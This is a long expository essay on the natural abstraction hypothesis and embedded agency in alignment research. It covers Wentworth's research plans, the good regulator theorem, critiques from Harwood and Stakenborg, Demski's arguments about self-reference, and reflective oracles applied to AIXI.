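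This is compatible with the 2025 update's claim that it does not matter whether a human or an alien studies a gas, if that claim covers only observers who can measure the gas's energy, volume and number of particles. An alien that could detect only the gas's color would not arrive at these three quantities just by looking.

Soto also asked why this didn't worry Wentworth, whose plan for aligning AI involves finding suitable concepts inside a system and redirecting the system toward them. An AI system that cared about some tiny arrangement of molecules might have concepts that suit that goal and that people would not recognize. Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence, which includes the ability to learn almost any natural abstraction when it becomes useful. People don't keep track of every such abstraction, but he thinks they could learn nearly all of them if they needed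 to, and he expects the same of AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous.

The two then agreed that agents can overcome the limits of their senses. Human eyes can't see infrared light, but people discovered it and built thermal cameras, and now they reason about heat patterns almost as if they could see them. Agents that keep extending what they can detect in this way should end up able to track much the same things, whatever senses they started with. Soto found this plausible but wanted quantitative arguments for it, and he thought researchers should measure how far different agents actually converge.

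Shalizi and Moore describe a precise version of this process. They start with whatever an observer can measure and ask whether past measurements help predict future ones better than the current measurements alone. If so, the observer is missing a variable. For example, the way a piece of iron responds to a magnetic field depends on the fields it has been in before, but someone who also measures its current magnetization no longer needs that history. The process stops when past measurements no longer improve the predictions, and Shalizi and Moore prove that for any given starting measurements there is a unique simplest set of states at which it can stop.

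The starting point therefore depends on the observer, and the rest follows from the physics. Different starting points can lead to the same states. For an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, measuring pressure and volume gives the same states as measuring temperature and entropy. But starting with the density at each point in a fluid leads to fluid mechanics, while starting with only the totals leads to thermodynamics. Shalizi and Moore see no conflict between these descriptions, because they are used to answer different questions.

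### Why an agent with many possible goals needs a full model

Wentworth's answer to Soto about general intelligence draws on a theorem from his *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in a paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Wentworth objected that they had shown only that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. A device that copies its input straight to its output could meet this condition, though nobody would call it a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains that results of this kind have no bearing on what happens inside the regulator.

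Wentworth's repaired version adds a memory. The regulator makes an observation X of a system whose state is S, keeps some record M of it, and loses the rest. Later it receives more information, Y, and chooses an action using only M and Y. Wentworth thinks of Y as identifying the game the regulator is playing. To save storage, the regulator keeps the smallest record that still lets it play every game as well as possible.

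The theorem is that if there are enough different games, M must contain exactly the same information as P(S | X), the probability of each state of the system given the observation. The proof has two parts:

- Suppose two observations lead to the same probabilities. Then the best move is the same in every game, and a regulator that stored the difference between them would be wasting memory.
- Suppose they lead to different probabilities. "Enough games" means that there is then at least one game in which the best moves differ, so the regulator must be able to tell the two observations apart.

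For example, suppose a woman looks at the sky in the morning and decides in the afternoon whether to take an umbrella. She needs to remember only whether rain seemed likely enough to take one. But if someone might offer her a bet on rain at any odds, she has to remember the probability itself.

This answers the worry about goals well, because an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need to do must keep everything that might matter, and agents with very different final goals may be in this position. But it doesn't answer the worry about senses, because the probabilities depend on X. Two agents observing the same system through different instruments can need quite different records, and only the argument about thermal cameras gives a reason to expect their records to become more alike.

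The theorem also gives no reason to expect M to be small. It explains why the agent would keep more information, while in the gas example chaos makes most of that information useless. The natural abstraction hypothesis needs both the theorem and the argument from chaos, because an agent with many possible goals might have to remember nearly everything in a world without something like chaos.

### Cameras, pixels and scoring rules

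Alfred Harwood argued in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) that when minds converge on the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because they are similar. He looked for differences that would stop two minds from converging, and asked whether supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis would accept each failure to converge as evidence against it.

In one of Harwood's examples, two systems with the same goals view the same scene, one through a color camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first will form the concept of blue. Harwood expected the theory's supporters to attribute this difference to the cameras. He also expected them to discount the case of a Sentinel Islander, who has no concept of a laptop because he has never come across one.

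His main example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. The player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A player with plenty of memory could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels, but one limited to a short program would do better to use the concepts of top half and bottom half.

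Harwood then imagines two players that both have to run short programs and differ only in their scoring rules. Player A uses the rule above. Player B scores a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the four-by-four square in the middle. B will have concepts of the rim and the middle, but will not need a concept of halves. So the players see the same world in the same way and still form different abstractions. Harwood concludes that if all these differences excuse a failure to converge, the hypothesis is close to the trivial claim that exactly similar minds form the same concepts.

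Wentworth replied in the comments that he would not accept all of Harwood's excuses. He agreed that the two systems must live in mostly the same environment. He did not think they need similar senses, though he expects that the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. Humans, for instance, found uses for infrared, ultraviolet and radio waves only after a lot of scientific progress. He also did not think the systems need similar goals, memory limits or training pressures. He said one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find systems that differed in these ways and failed to converge, even though their situations rewarded general-purpose abilities and they had acquired them.

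He also expects each environment to have a discrete list of natural abstractions, so that an agent with narrow goals or poor senses will use some of them and ignore others, without filling the gaps with intermediate concepts. He wrote, "Reasoning which is both cheap and correct routes through natural abstractions." An agent could do without them, for example by simulating everything at the level of quantum physics, but that would take an enormous amount of computation.

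Harwood suggested that a blind and deaf person who could only smell would form different abstractions from a sighted person. Some commenters thought Harwood had underestimated what people can do with limited senses. One replied that deafblind people can learn to follow speech by putting a hand on the speaker's face, a method called Tadoma, and that in practice they use the same abstractions as everyone else.

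The pixel game is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because goals determine the concepts in this game due to the grid's lack of structure. The pixels start in a random arrangement, and each one keeps its color until the player flips it, so no pixel carries information about any other. A scoring rule could reward any of 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) patterns, and nothing about the grid favors halves over rims. By the regulator theorem, a player that saw the grid once and learned the scoring rule later would have to remember all 36 pixels.

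The gas is at the opposite extreme, since physics leaves only one useful summary. A commenter on Soto's conversation thought this made the gas a misleading guide to the rest of the world. Realistic situations may have a huge number of equally valid abstractions at many levels of detail, and an agent with limited resources will learn the few that serve its goals. It might also struggle to learn new ones on demand, because a new concept often depends on layers of other concepts. Wentworth's discrete list could be very long, and two capable agents could have learned mostly different parts of it.

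Harwood reports a proposal by Alex Altair that would make the disagreement easier to test. Altair suggests that small changes to an agent's goals should change its abstractions only slightly, and that it should take exponentially different goals to produce very different abstractions. Testing this would require measures of similarity between goals and between sets of abstractions, and Harwood knew of no work that provided them.

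### Observation as a physical interaction

Margot Stakenborg, who has a background in theoretical physics and the philosophy of physics, objected in February 2026 that the natural abstraction hypothesis and similar ideas place observers outside the physical world, where they receive information passively. Real observers have to interact with what they observe. A thermometer takes heat from the bath it measures, a finger deforms the surface it touches, and a telescope absorbs the light it collects.

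The size of the effect depends on the scale. Suppose a thermometer needs 10 joules to warm by one degree, and someone moves it from a room at 20°C to a bath with 100 liters of water at 40°C. The bath cools by about 0.0005 degrees. If they instead put it in a thimble with two milliliters of water at 40°C, the water cools by about 11 degrees, and the reading depends more on the thermometer's starting temperature than on the water's. Stakenborg concludes that the data an observer gets always reflects the scale at which it interacts with the world, even when the disturbance is small enough to ignore.

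Stakenborg also offered a different explanation for why current AI systems resemble one another. They learn from photographs that people chose to take, with cameras that record the light people can see, and from text about things that interest people. If this is the reason, the similarities that the mind-first approach finds may reflect this shared human record. Comparing networks trained on very different kinds of measurement would test this.

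Her objection to the gas example is less convincing. To define entropy in classical physics, one divides the possible states of the molecules into small cells and counts the cells, and nothing in the theory fixes the cell size. But for a fixed number of molecules, making the cells smaller adds the same amount to the entropy of every large-scale state, so the differences in entropy between those states stay the same. The total energy of an isolated gas also stays constant, however one draws the cells.

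In *How macrostates come about?* (2017), Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó go further than Stakenborg by including the observer in the mathematics. Building on work by Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker, they consider the joint states of an observer and a system, and ask which of these their interaction allows. A macrostate is then a set of system states that corresponds to its own separate set of observer states.

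Suppose a gas has four possible states, numbered 1 to 4, and a thermometer has four, labeled a to d. If the thermometer can be in a or b only when the gas is in 1 or 2, and in c or d only when the gas is in 3 or 4, then the gas has two macrostates relative to this thermometer. If b is also possible when the gas is in 3, then on the strict definition all four gas states form a single macrostate. Gömöri and his coauthors also discuss looser definitions that allow for some error. A pressure gauge may divide the same gas differently, but for any given instrument, the macrostates are a matter of physical fact, not opinion.

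Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that act on a system. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought that heat and useful work differ only for beings who can control some forms of energy and not others. Robertson and Prunkl favor describing thermodynamics relative to the operations an agent can perform, but argue that this does not make it subjective, because what an agent can do is a physical fact.

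One of their examples shows why an agent's abilities matter. In a spin echo experiment, atomic nuclei in a magnetic field rotate at slightly different rates, so they drift out of step and their combined signal fades. A radio pulse then reverses the pattern, and the signal comes back. Someone who could only watch would have thought the information was lost. Nobody can do this to the molecules of a gas, so the territory-first argument still holds, but it depends partly on what agents can do to gases.

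### Depending on an observer who is outside the system

An abstraction can depend on an observer who is not part of the system. Demski and Garrabrant's video game player, Alexei, is outside the game he plays. If he has a black-and-white monitor, he will probably not form the concept of a blue door.

In Shalizi and Moore's theory, the observer is a function that takes the complete state of the system and returns a measurement. Changing this function can change the resulting macrostates, but not how the system behaves. Wentworth's regulator does act, but its actions affect only the outcome of the game. The state S that it has to model is already settled and contains neither the regulator nor its memory.

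An abstraction can also be the same for everyone when the observer is inside the system being modeled. Suppose a physicist sits in a perfectly sealed and insulated room. The total energy in the room, including the energy in her body, stays constant whatever she thinks or does, and someone studying the room from outside would also find that total useful. But she still has to model her own body to work out the total, and moving her instruments disturbs the air.

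The dispute between Soto and Wentworth does not resolve the problems of self-inclusion and influence. Soto's view requires a theorist to specify whose senses and goals a summary belongs to, while Wentworth and Lorell hold that this is often unnecessary. Neither view explains how a physicist should represent herself, or what she should do when her forecast changes the thing she is forecasting. Even Gömöri and his coauthors, who treat the observer as a physical system, ask only how its states correspond to the states of something else.

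The missing factor is the observer's own actions. In pinball, how far ahead players can predict the ball depends on how they play, as well as on how precisely they can see it. Heninger's 12-bounce limit on prediction applies to a ball moving among the disks, and skilled players avoid that part of the table. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up ramps that score well and bring it back.

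A commenter on Harwood's post asked whether the environment in the pixel game includes the players. If the environment is only the grid, halves and rims are not part of it. If it includes player A, the top half reliably turns black, and anyone trying to predict the grid would want the concept of a top half. If A and B play on the same grid, A needs B's concepts of rim and middle to predict what B will do. To predict the whole grid, A must also predict which pixels A itself will flip, and it can't learn that by looking at the grid.

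## The case for a theory of abstraction first and self-reference later

An agent that has to predict its own actions needs a map that includes itself. Wentworth recognized this problem when he proposed the research program, writing in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* that the biggest barrier to a theory of embedded world-models is that things in the territory can read a map's predictions and make them false. He still wanted to start with maps that do not contain themselves, because he expected a good theory of these to supply the rules for maps that do.

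### Simple questions about maps

His argument starts with size. An agent whose map is smaller than its world has to leave most things out, so on Wentworth's view every embedded agent already depends on abstraction. He listed the simplest problems that a theory would have to solve:

- Given a process that makes maps, which questions can its maps answer? Someone who watches a cartographer at work should be able to tell what the street map will be good for.
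- Given a map and its relation to the territory, how do we translate questions between them? The distance from Times Square to the Metropolitan Museum becomes a distance between two symbols, multiplied by a scale.
- Given a territory, what kinds of questions can a much smaller map answer? Things with bark and branches usually have leaves, so a short description of trees in general goes a long way.
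- Given a territory and a kind of question, what is the smallest map that still gives accurate answers?
- Given a map and the questions it answers, which territories might it represent?
- Given several maps made for different purposes, how can we use them together? A construction crew may need both a street map and a map of the water mains to decide where to dig.

All of these questions make sense for a sealed box even if nobody inside is studying it. Wentworth thought answering them would also deal with several of the problems in Demski and Garrabrant's survey, such as what happens to an agent's goals when it replaces its world model with a better one.

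The hard case is a map that people act on, such as a traffic map whose recommended route fills up with drivers. Wentworth suggested that the mapmakers could do best by randomizing their recommendations among a few routes. They would then be playing a game against the drivers, and the best strategy would be an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. But to find an equilibrium we need to know what each side is trying to achieve, and it isn't obvious what counts as winning for a mapmaker. Wentworth expected the theory of ordinary maps to settle this, since it would already have to say what makes one map better than another. He also expected it to describe the processes that make maps, which a self-containing map has to represent. (Demski, in his replies, doubted that the standard would carry over so easily.)

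### Two levels of self-reference

Wentworth divided the later work into two levels. Level 1 is a theory of abstraction between causal graphs, including graphs that contain a representation of themselves. An agent needs this theory to make decisions, because setting a variable in its map must correspond to a real change in the territory, and the agent must know which variables represent its own computations and actions. Wentworth called these the minimum requirements for plans that work. He left open how an agent should reason about copies of itself, because he thought people could work that out once they had the theory.

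A map that includes a full picture of itself seems to need a smaller picture inside that one, and so on forever. Wentworth suggested storing a pointer instead, as programmers do, which is a marker that refers back to the whole map. But he warned against treating the entire agent this way, because its parts may have goals that conflict with those of the whole, and a marker that only gives the agent's location hides those goals. For the same reason, he wanted the theory to be computable, without an oracle that simply provides the answer.

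Level 2 is about changing the process that makes the maps. Suppose a town's old map shows one lake, and the council bans boats on it. A better survey finds two ponds that join only in wet years. The council has to decide what the ban means on the new map, and whether it ever referred to anything real. An agent that improves how it models the world faces this problem with all of its goals at once, and it has no independent view of the territory to check them against. Wentworth called this "hard mode". He granted that some kinds of self-improvement, such as making a program run faster, have little to do with abstraction, but he thought these were usually easier.

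### The mapmaker inside the territory

Wentworth's clearest attempt to put the modeler inside the world is his definition of a cartographic process, a causal model that contains both the territory and the map, in which the map is produced from the territory. The map matches the territory only if we can translate some class of questions about the territory into questions about the map and answer them reliably. In the example of a street map of New York, neither the streets nor the paper has to be a causal graph, but the process that connects them always is one, because accurate maps don't form by chance.

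The territory may be the whole mapmaking process, so a survey office could in principle map its own staff and printing press along with the streets. Wentworth said he wanted causal maps partly so that he could eventually map how maps are made.

The later theorems cover a narrower case. In the Telephone Theorem, the chain of air between a toaster and a thermometer is a cartographic process, but its territory is the toaster at an earlier time. Every arrow runs from the territory toward the map. If the territory is the whole process, it also includes the map's later effects, which the theorem does not cover.

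Wentworth also conjectured informally, without offering a proof, that the arrows on a map can come to match those in a territory in two ways. Either someone has grouped many variables into one, as when we treat all the air molecules in a room as a gas with a temperature, or something in the territory makes them match, as a thermostat does when it brings a room to the temperature on its dial.

Wentworth also suspected that probabilities could be interpreted without an agent outside the world or an endlessly repeated experiment. He began with a map that has to answer only one yes-or-no question. Suppose Google's cars have photographed every street in New York, and all we want to know is whether Times Square is more than a mile from the Metropolitan Museum. Wentworth proved that the smallest map that keeps all the relevant information is a single number, the probability of "yes" given the photographs.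 Any other summary that keeps all the relevant information must contain enough to work out this number. A mechanical process could compute it without having anything we would call beliefs.

A commenter objected that this probability also depends on how likely the answer was before anyone took the photographs, and asked what such a prior could mean without an agent to hold it. Wentworth accepted the point about priors and said he had never intended to get rid of them. So the theorem explains what a probability summarizes, but it still needs a prior distribution, as the later theorems do.

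### Forgetting the sum of two dice

Randomization seemed important for self-containing maps, and Wentworth wanted to show that it could follow from a theory about throwing information away. In his exchange with Demski, he imagined rolling two dice, looking at them, and then forgetting everything about their sum while remembering as much as possible about the roll. Forgetting the sum means going back to the beliefs you had about it before the roll, such as a probability of 6/36 for a seven.

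Suppose a fixed rule determines what you believe after each roll. Only a pair of ones adds up to two. If any other roll left you with a different belief than a pair of ones does, you could infer from that belief that the sum wasn't two. So every roll must lead to the same belief, which means you have to forget the roll completely.

A random rule does much better. One commenter's method is to pick, for each of the 11 possible sums, a random pair of dice that adds up to it, and then to replace the pair for the true sum with your actual roll. If you rolled a three and a five, your list might be:

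(1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (1,4), (3,3), (6,1), (3,5), (6,3), (5,5), (5,6), (6,6)

You remember only the list. You know your roll is on it, but not which pair it is, and each pair now has the probability its sum had at the start. The probability of (3,5) is therefore 5/36, up from 1/36 before the roll, and your beliefs about the sum have not changed.

A roll of two dice contains log₂ 36, or about 5.17, bits, and the sum accounts for 3.27 of them. Someone with the list is uncertain only about the sum, so the list preserves the other 1.90 bits, which is the most any method can preserve. The best fixed rule preserves none.

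Wentworth's *How to Throw Away Information* gives a smaller version, in which you try to forget the sum of two coins whose sides are marked 0 and 1. The best random rule keeps half a bit of information about the coins. If the coins differ, you remember which one was the 1, and if they are the same, you pick one of those two memories at random. Forgetting only whether the sum is odd or even doesn't require randomness, because you can remember the first coin and forget the second.

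Wentworth's example is meant to connect uncertainty with the deliberate unpredictability that players use to confuse their opponents, two kinds of randomness that people usually treat separately. In his game, one player runs a copy of the other's program and then chooses whatever beats the copy's move. He suggested that the first player should throw away any information that its own move contains about the copy's move. Its choice would then have to be random, and perhaps the usual equilibria of game theory would follow from discarding that information alone. He said that this did not seem to be quite the right rule, and he left the question open.

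A rule about forgetting does not include the player's goal of winning, so it gives no reason to prefer a fair coin to a biased one. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The second player has a copy of the first, plays whatever the copy plays, and wins if the two sides match. If the first player and its copy each toss a fair coin, neither move reveals anything about the other, and the first player wins half the time. The moves reveal just as little if both coins land heads 90% of the time, but then the second player wins 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The dice example does show that forgetting can require randomness, even when nothing in the world reacts to what you remember.

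Commenters also found that an agent sometimes has to forget more than Wentworth's bound implies. If you see only one of two coins and have to forget their sum, you have to forget your coin entirely, because any change in your belief about it also changes your belief about the sum. The bound would allow you to keep half a bit, which is the average uncertainty about your coin that remains once the sum is known. Wentworth agreed that the bound can't always be reached. This limit matters for embedded agents, which have normally seen only part of whatever they are reasoning about.

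### Finding a model inside a physical system

If agents are ordinary parts of the world, a theory needs a way to identify which parts contain models. Wentworth's example from 2019 is a seismologist with many unreliable earthquake sensors and no training in statistics. She uses her intuition to give each sensor one score for going off and another for staying silent, then adds up the scores.

Without realizing it, she is using a naive Bayes model, in which one hidden variable explains all the readings, and the readings are independent once we know its value. Here the hidden variable is whether there is an earthquake. This independence is the mediation condition of natural latents, and it lets us add up the evidence from different sensors if we measure it in logarithms. If one sensor goes off eight times as often during an earthquake as otherwise, and another twice as often, then hearing both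 multiplies the odds of an earthquake by 16. In base-2 logarithms, that is 3 + 1 = 4.

Wentworth turned this into a test for any system that takes in readings x₁ to xₙ and produces an output f(x). The system contains a naive Bayes model if we can find a constant c and functions G and g₁ to gₙ such that, for every possible set of readings,

G(f(x)) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

G translates the system's output into log odds, c gives the odds before any readings, and each g gives the evidence from one sensor. The seismologist's sum passes with G leaving the output unchanged. A system that outputs x₁ + x₂x₃ does not pass. Taking logarithms would turn the product alone into a sum, but no single rescaling of the output works for both the sum and the product.

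A system can pass the test even if its model is inaccurate. The seismologist would still be using this model if her scores were badly wrong, just as a person can hold a false belief. For Wentworth, this made it an objective fact that a system represents the world in a particular way. The test also doesn't require drawing a line between an agent and its environment beforehand. We can treat the world as one computation, pick any piece of it, and check whether that piece contains a model. An agent with a reliable test of this kind might use it to find itself in its own map, which is one of the things level 1 requires.

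A commenter soon pointed out that the test's equation holds for every system if G and all the g's are constants. Wentworth agreed that the test needed further assumptions to rule this out, but said he didn't yet know which ones were right.

He also tried it on a real system, a set of equations biologists had developed to describe how the bacterium E. coli moves in response to chemicals. In 2019 he had written that the idea was stable under approximation, but in *The Plan − 2023 Version* he reported that the calculation was extremely unstable and the problem badly underspecified. He concluded that he had left out some of what people rely on when they see a thing as an agent. One candidate for the missing constraint is that the variables in an agent's model should correspond to things in its surroundings, and he considers how they correspond to be a central question of abstraction.

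### What the plans put off

Since 2021, Wentworth has usually published his research plan at the end of each year. These plans show what became of the two levels.

*The Plan* (2021), by John Wentworth, puts abstraction first. It then turns to what he calls selection theorems, which would explain why processes such as evolution and neural network training tend to produce certain internal structures. Wentworth hoped to demonstrate efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in the first half of 2022, and expected the field to have a workable roadmap within about five years.

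The 2021 plan also reinterprets one of the standard problems of self-reference. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had studied "tiling" agents, which make copies of themselves, by asking how a logical proof system can prove things about its successor. Wentworth thought this was too narrow, and that such agents were better seen as a starting point for a theory of evolution, with small copying errors as mutations.

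This may well be a better way to study living things, but it leaves out the self-reference. An agent that has to trust its successor needs a model of that successor, and so more or less a model of itself. A bacterium, by contrast, can divide without modeling bacteria, and a biologist can confirm with a microscope that it has divided.

By 2023, Wentworth was describing abstraction as a bottleneck for understanding embedded agency. He gave three examples:

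- *Tiling agents.* He estimated that 80% of this problem is to say precisely what makes one thing a copy of another.
- *The pointers problem.* Someone who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, and not just to believe that it is, but "the tree" is a variable in that person's model. We need a general way to connect such variables to things in the world.
- *Ontological crises.* A person who learns that trees are made of atoms should still be able to care about trees.

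These three good reasons to want a theory of abstraction all concern how a mind's concepts relate to the world, but none of them requires a model that includes itself. For example, a forester could care about her trees even if nobody ever acted on a forecast.

The main goal of the 2023 plan is a "grand theorem", which would show that certain structures inside trained or evolved systems come to match natural abstractions in their environment. The plan lists embedded tiling agents as later work. Even then, the starting question is what a wide variety of minds would recognize as a thing that makes copies of itself. Those minds are observers of the thing, and Wentworth does not ask how it looks to itself.

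The theory had advanced technically by then, because natural latents work for finite systems. Wentworth also counted it as an improvement that they need no graph and work with any probability distribution. This makes the theory more general, but in 2019 he had insisted on causal graphs because an agent can't consider its options without them. The newer theorems don't cover what happens when someone sets a variable by hand.

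In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell describe natural latents as a major foothold and say they are now looking for the next one. They still have no answer to the questions about diagrams, representation, high-level laws and the insides of networks, and they add the question of how to sample, meaning how to go from the summary back to the details. Given the temperature of a gas, for example, we might want to generate a realistic arrangement of the molecules in one corner of the box. But those molecules depend on the ones just outside the corner, so we first need a realistic arrangement of those, and nobody knows how to sample that either.

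The list leaves out maps that contain themselves, maps that change their territory, and agents that represent their own choices. These omissions follow from Wentworth's decision in 2019 to start with simple questions, since nearly everything on the list is a version of those questions. Natural latents partly answer the question of how to translate between maps, and the repaired regulator theorem answers one about the smallest useful map. Asking what we can learn about a map from the process that made it is close to the mind-first approach, which Wentworth and Lorell call wide open.

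Other people's work on natural abstraction shows a similar pattern. By February 2026, the *Natural Abstraction* page on LessWrong, the online forum where Wentworth publishes, listed several dozen posts on topics that included brain scans, language models, clustering and the philosophy of language. A few titles concern agents, such as "Agency As a Natural Abstraction" from 2022, but none mentions self-reference or a model that includes the agent who made it. Wentworth and Lorell's work on stochastic natural latents also concerns distributions that someone has already supplied.

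Wentworth predicted that the rules for maps that contain themselves would follow from a theory of ordinary maps. This has not been properly tested, because his prediction was about a finished theory, and he and Lorell say theirs is unfinished. The results so far give one reason to doubt it. When a forecast changes what it forecasts, someone must find a distribution that will still be correct after people act on it before anyone can check mediation or redundancy.

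## The case for building self-reference in from the start

Demski had a more basic worry about that distribution. In a 2019 comment on *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, he wrote that it wasn't clear what kind of thing an embedded agent's beliefs should be. If they aren't ordinary probabilities, a theory that starts from ordinary probabilities rests on a wrong assumption.

### What self-reference rules out

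Demski thought Wentworth's plan might work. Someone who studied only maps that don't contain themselves might still find the right notion of abstraction if they paid close attention to what felt wrong along the way. But a theorist who leaves out self-reference can make "a wide variety of tempting simplifications." Including it makes the problem harder, but also gives more guidance by eliminating many candidate theories early.

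In logic, for example, we can treat nearly every statement as either true or false as long as no statement refers to itself. "This sentence is false" can't be either, and Demski thought paradoxes like this might call for a logic with other kinds of truth value.

Probability might need a similar change. Suppose a friend will find out whether you think she is more likely to order tea or coffee, and will then order the other. The only belief she can't prove wrong is fifty-fifty. You would also say fifty-fifty about a coin hidden under a cup, but you could settle that by lifting the cup, while learning more about your friend wouldn't settle what she will order. Demski suspected that these two probabilities might be fundamentally different things, one measuring ignorance and the other arising because the event depends on your belief about it. He thought the concept of abstraction might split in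 the same way.

Wentworth was more confident that the answer would look like probability. But he agreed that nobody had an interpretation covering both the coin and the friend, and that finding one might take more than a theory of how maps correspond to territories.

Demski also doubted that the standard for a good map would carry over, because a mapmaker who cares only about accuracy can do well by making the territory easier to predict, for example by forecasting a bank run that happens because of the forecast. This can't happen with a sealed box, so nobody studying sealed boxes would think to guard against it.

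He did grant that good behavior under self-reference sometimes comes from work on something else, as Wentworth hoped it would. The philosopher Hartry Field worked on the sorites paradox (how many grains of sand make a heap?) and ended up with a theory of sentences that refer to their own truth. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, also handles self-reference well. But starting with the easier case worked only because both approaches gave up its usual assumptions, classical logic for Field and standard Bayesian reasoning for logical induction.

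### One decision or a lifetime of learning

The two also pictured agents differently. Wentworth imagined the universe as a giant circuit, and an agent as one finite piece of it with a box drawn around it. Information enters the box, the piece calculates, and one decision comes out. Demski said Wentworth should picture an agent as something more like a flow through a fluid.

His main reason was that a reasoner with limited computing power can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. It may have all the relevant facts and still not have learned how to respond to them. A theory can therefore guarantee that the agent's decisions will improve over time, provided it survives, but not that any single decision will be right.

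He also thought that giving an agent a ready-made decision problem hides the question of how the agent got into that situation. He rejected the standard version of the smoking lesion for this reason. In this puzzle, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, smoking itself is harmless, and the agent has to decide whether to smoke. He doubted that anything structured like an agent would exist without a learning process somewhere in its past, unless it was a Boltzmann brain, a mind assembled by random fluctuations.

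Wentworth said Demski had largely convinced him that these issues matter, but not that anyone should start with them. He gave the example of cats. Long before anyone had heard of evolution, people knew that cats pursue goals, and had worked out some of what cats want and what they can't be taught. Cats also learn only a little before they die, so a theorem about unlimited learning doesn't describe them well. Wentworth expected that nobody would make much progress on understanding the processes that produce agents before knowing what an agent is.

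Demski thought this overstated the case. Wentworth's own analysis of single-celled organisms compared them to gradient descent, which improves by small steps, rather than to a machine that works out the best action. Cats don't get everything right the first time either. Researchers had already studied the single decision much more because it is easier to analyze, so easy discoveries were more likely to remain on the neglected side.

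He also conceded a weakness in his own position, that theories of long-run learning tend to avoid finite problems. At times he had even called learning the easy version and the single decision the hard one. He told Wentworth that he had no sense Wentworth was making a mistake and that Wentworth should continue if he was making progress, though he suspected they still disagreed about more than research priorities.

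Wentworth's cat example is a good argument for studying agents before studying evolution, because it shows that an observer can recognize an agent in its surroundings without knowing where the agent came from. But the observers in the example are people studying cats, so it leaves open whether an agent could recognize itself in the same way.

Another commenter asked Wentworth where the box should go and whether it included a knee reflex. The commenter had arranged his bedroom to make himself read more, and the room seemed to him more like part of his optimizing than his startle response did. Wentworth answered that the boundary is fuzzy on the input side, where it could lie at the eye or the optic nerve. On the output side, it contains whatever you assume you control when you plan, so your car can be part of you while you are driving it.

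### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

Demski told Wentworth that he might once have said reflective oracles had essentially solved the single-decision case, but that this was a slight overstatement. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute itself. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced an oracle that answers questions about programs that consult it.

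No device can always predict the output of programs that can consult it, because someone could write a program that looks up the prediction about itself and does the opposite. Reflective oracles avoid this contradiction by working with probabilities. The programs can toss coins, and a query consists of a program T, an input x and a number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability that T outputs 1 on x is above p, and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds are needed to avoid the contradiction.

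*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) works through a program that queries an oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is more than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the chance were above one half, the oracle would always return yes and the program would never output 1. If the chance were below one half, the oracle would always return no and the program would always output 1. So the chance must be exactly one half, and the oracle must return yes half the time.

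If the program asked about 70% instead, the same argument shows that its chance of outputting 1 would have to be exactly 70%. The oracle would then have to answer yes 30% of the time.

A program can estimate its own chances, or any other program's, by repeated halving. It first queries whether the chance is above 1/2, then queries 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer. Ten queries narrow the chance down to within about a thousandth. Because the program never has to simulate anything, it doesn't get stuck in an endless regress of simulating itself.

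This makes reflective oracles useful for games. If each player predicts the other by running the other's program, neither ever finishes. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup is poisoned by reasoning about what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks. They wanted a set of strategies that is broad enough to learn from and also contains the best replies of players who consider every strategy in the set. Game theorists call finding such a set the grain of truth problem, and for decades they had solved it only for small sets.

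Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why it is hard to give each player a list of possible strategies that includes the other's best one. If your opponent's best strategy isn't on your list, you can add it. But this changes your beliefs, so your own best strategy may change to one that isn't on your opponent's list. When your opponent adds it, their best strategy may change again. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a set that contains every computable strategy as well as the best replies. Players who randomly pick a hypothesis in proportion to its current probability, and act as if it were true, will learn to play almost as well as possible against one another, even if they don't know the game's rules.

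Of the four demands, reflective oracles meet self-inclusion directly. They also handle influence among programs that use the oracle, since the oracle's answers are still correct after the programs react to them. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano showed that such programs can implement a form of causal decision theory, so their framework also covers an agent's own choices.

But reflective oracles do not meet the size requirement, because no program can compute one exactly. The best result is that some are limit-computable, which means a program can keep revising its answers so that they approach the right ones, but can never determine how close they are. Demski called the oracles "basically unrealistic", and Wentworth's 2019 plan had excluded oracles from the start.

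### Universal agents inside their universes

Recent work applies the same idea to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which is too hard to compute to appear in any of the environments it considers. AIXI is built on Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by mixing the forecasts of every program of a certain kind, giving more weight to shorter programs. The mixture is harder to compute than any forecast in it. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that giving every program an oracle with fixed answers leaves this gap in place, because the mixture becomes harder to compute too. A reflective oracle, which can randomize its answers, closes the gap.

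*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines what goes wrong without a reflective oracle. People often assume that AIXI would fail if it treated its own actions as part of what it predicts, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of this claim. They defined "joint AIXI", which uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict the whole record of its actions and observations, and placed it in a very simple environment that repeats each action back to the agent.

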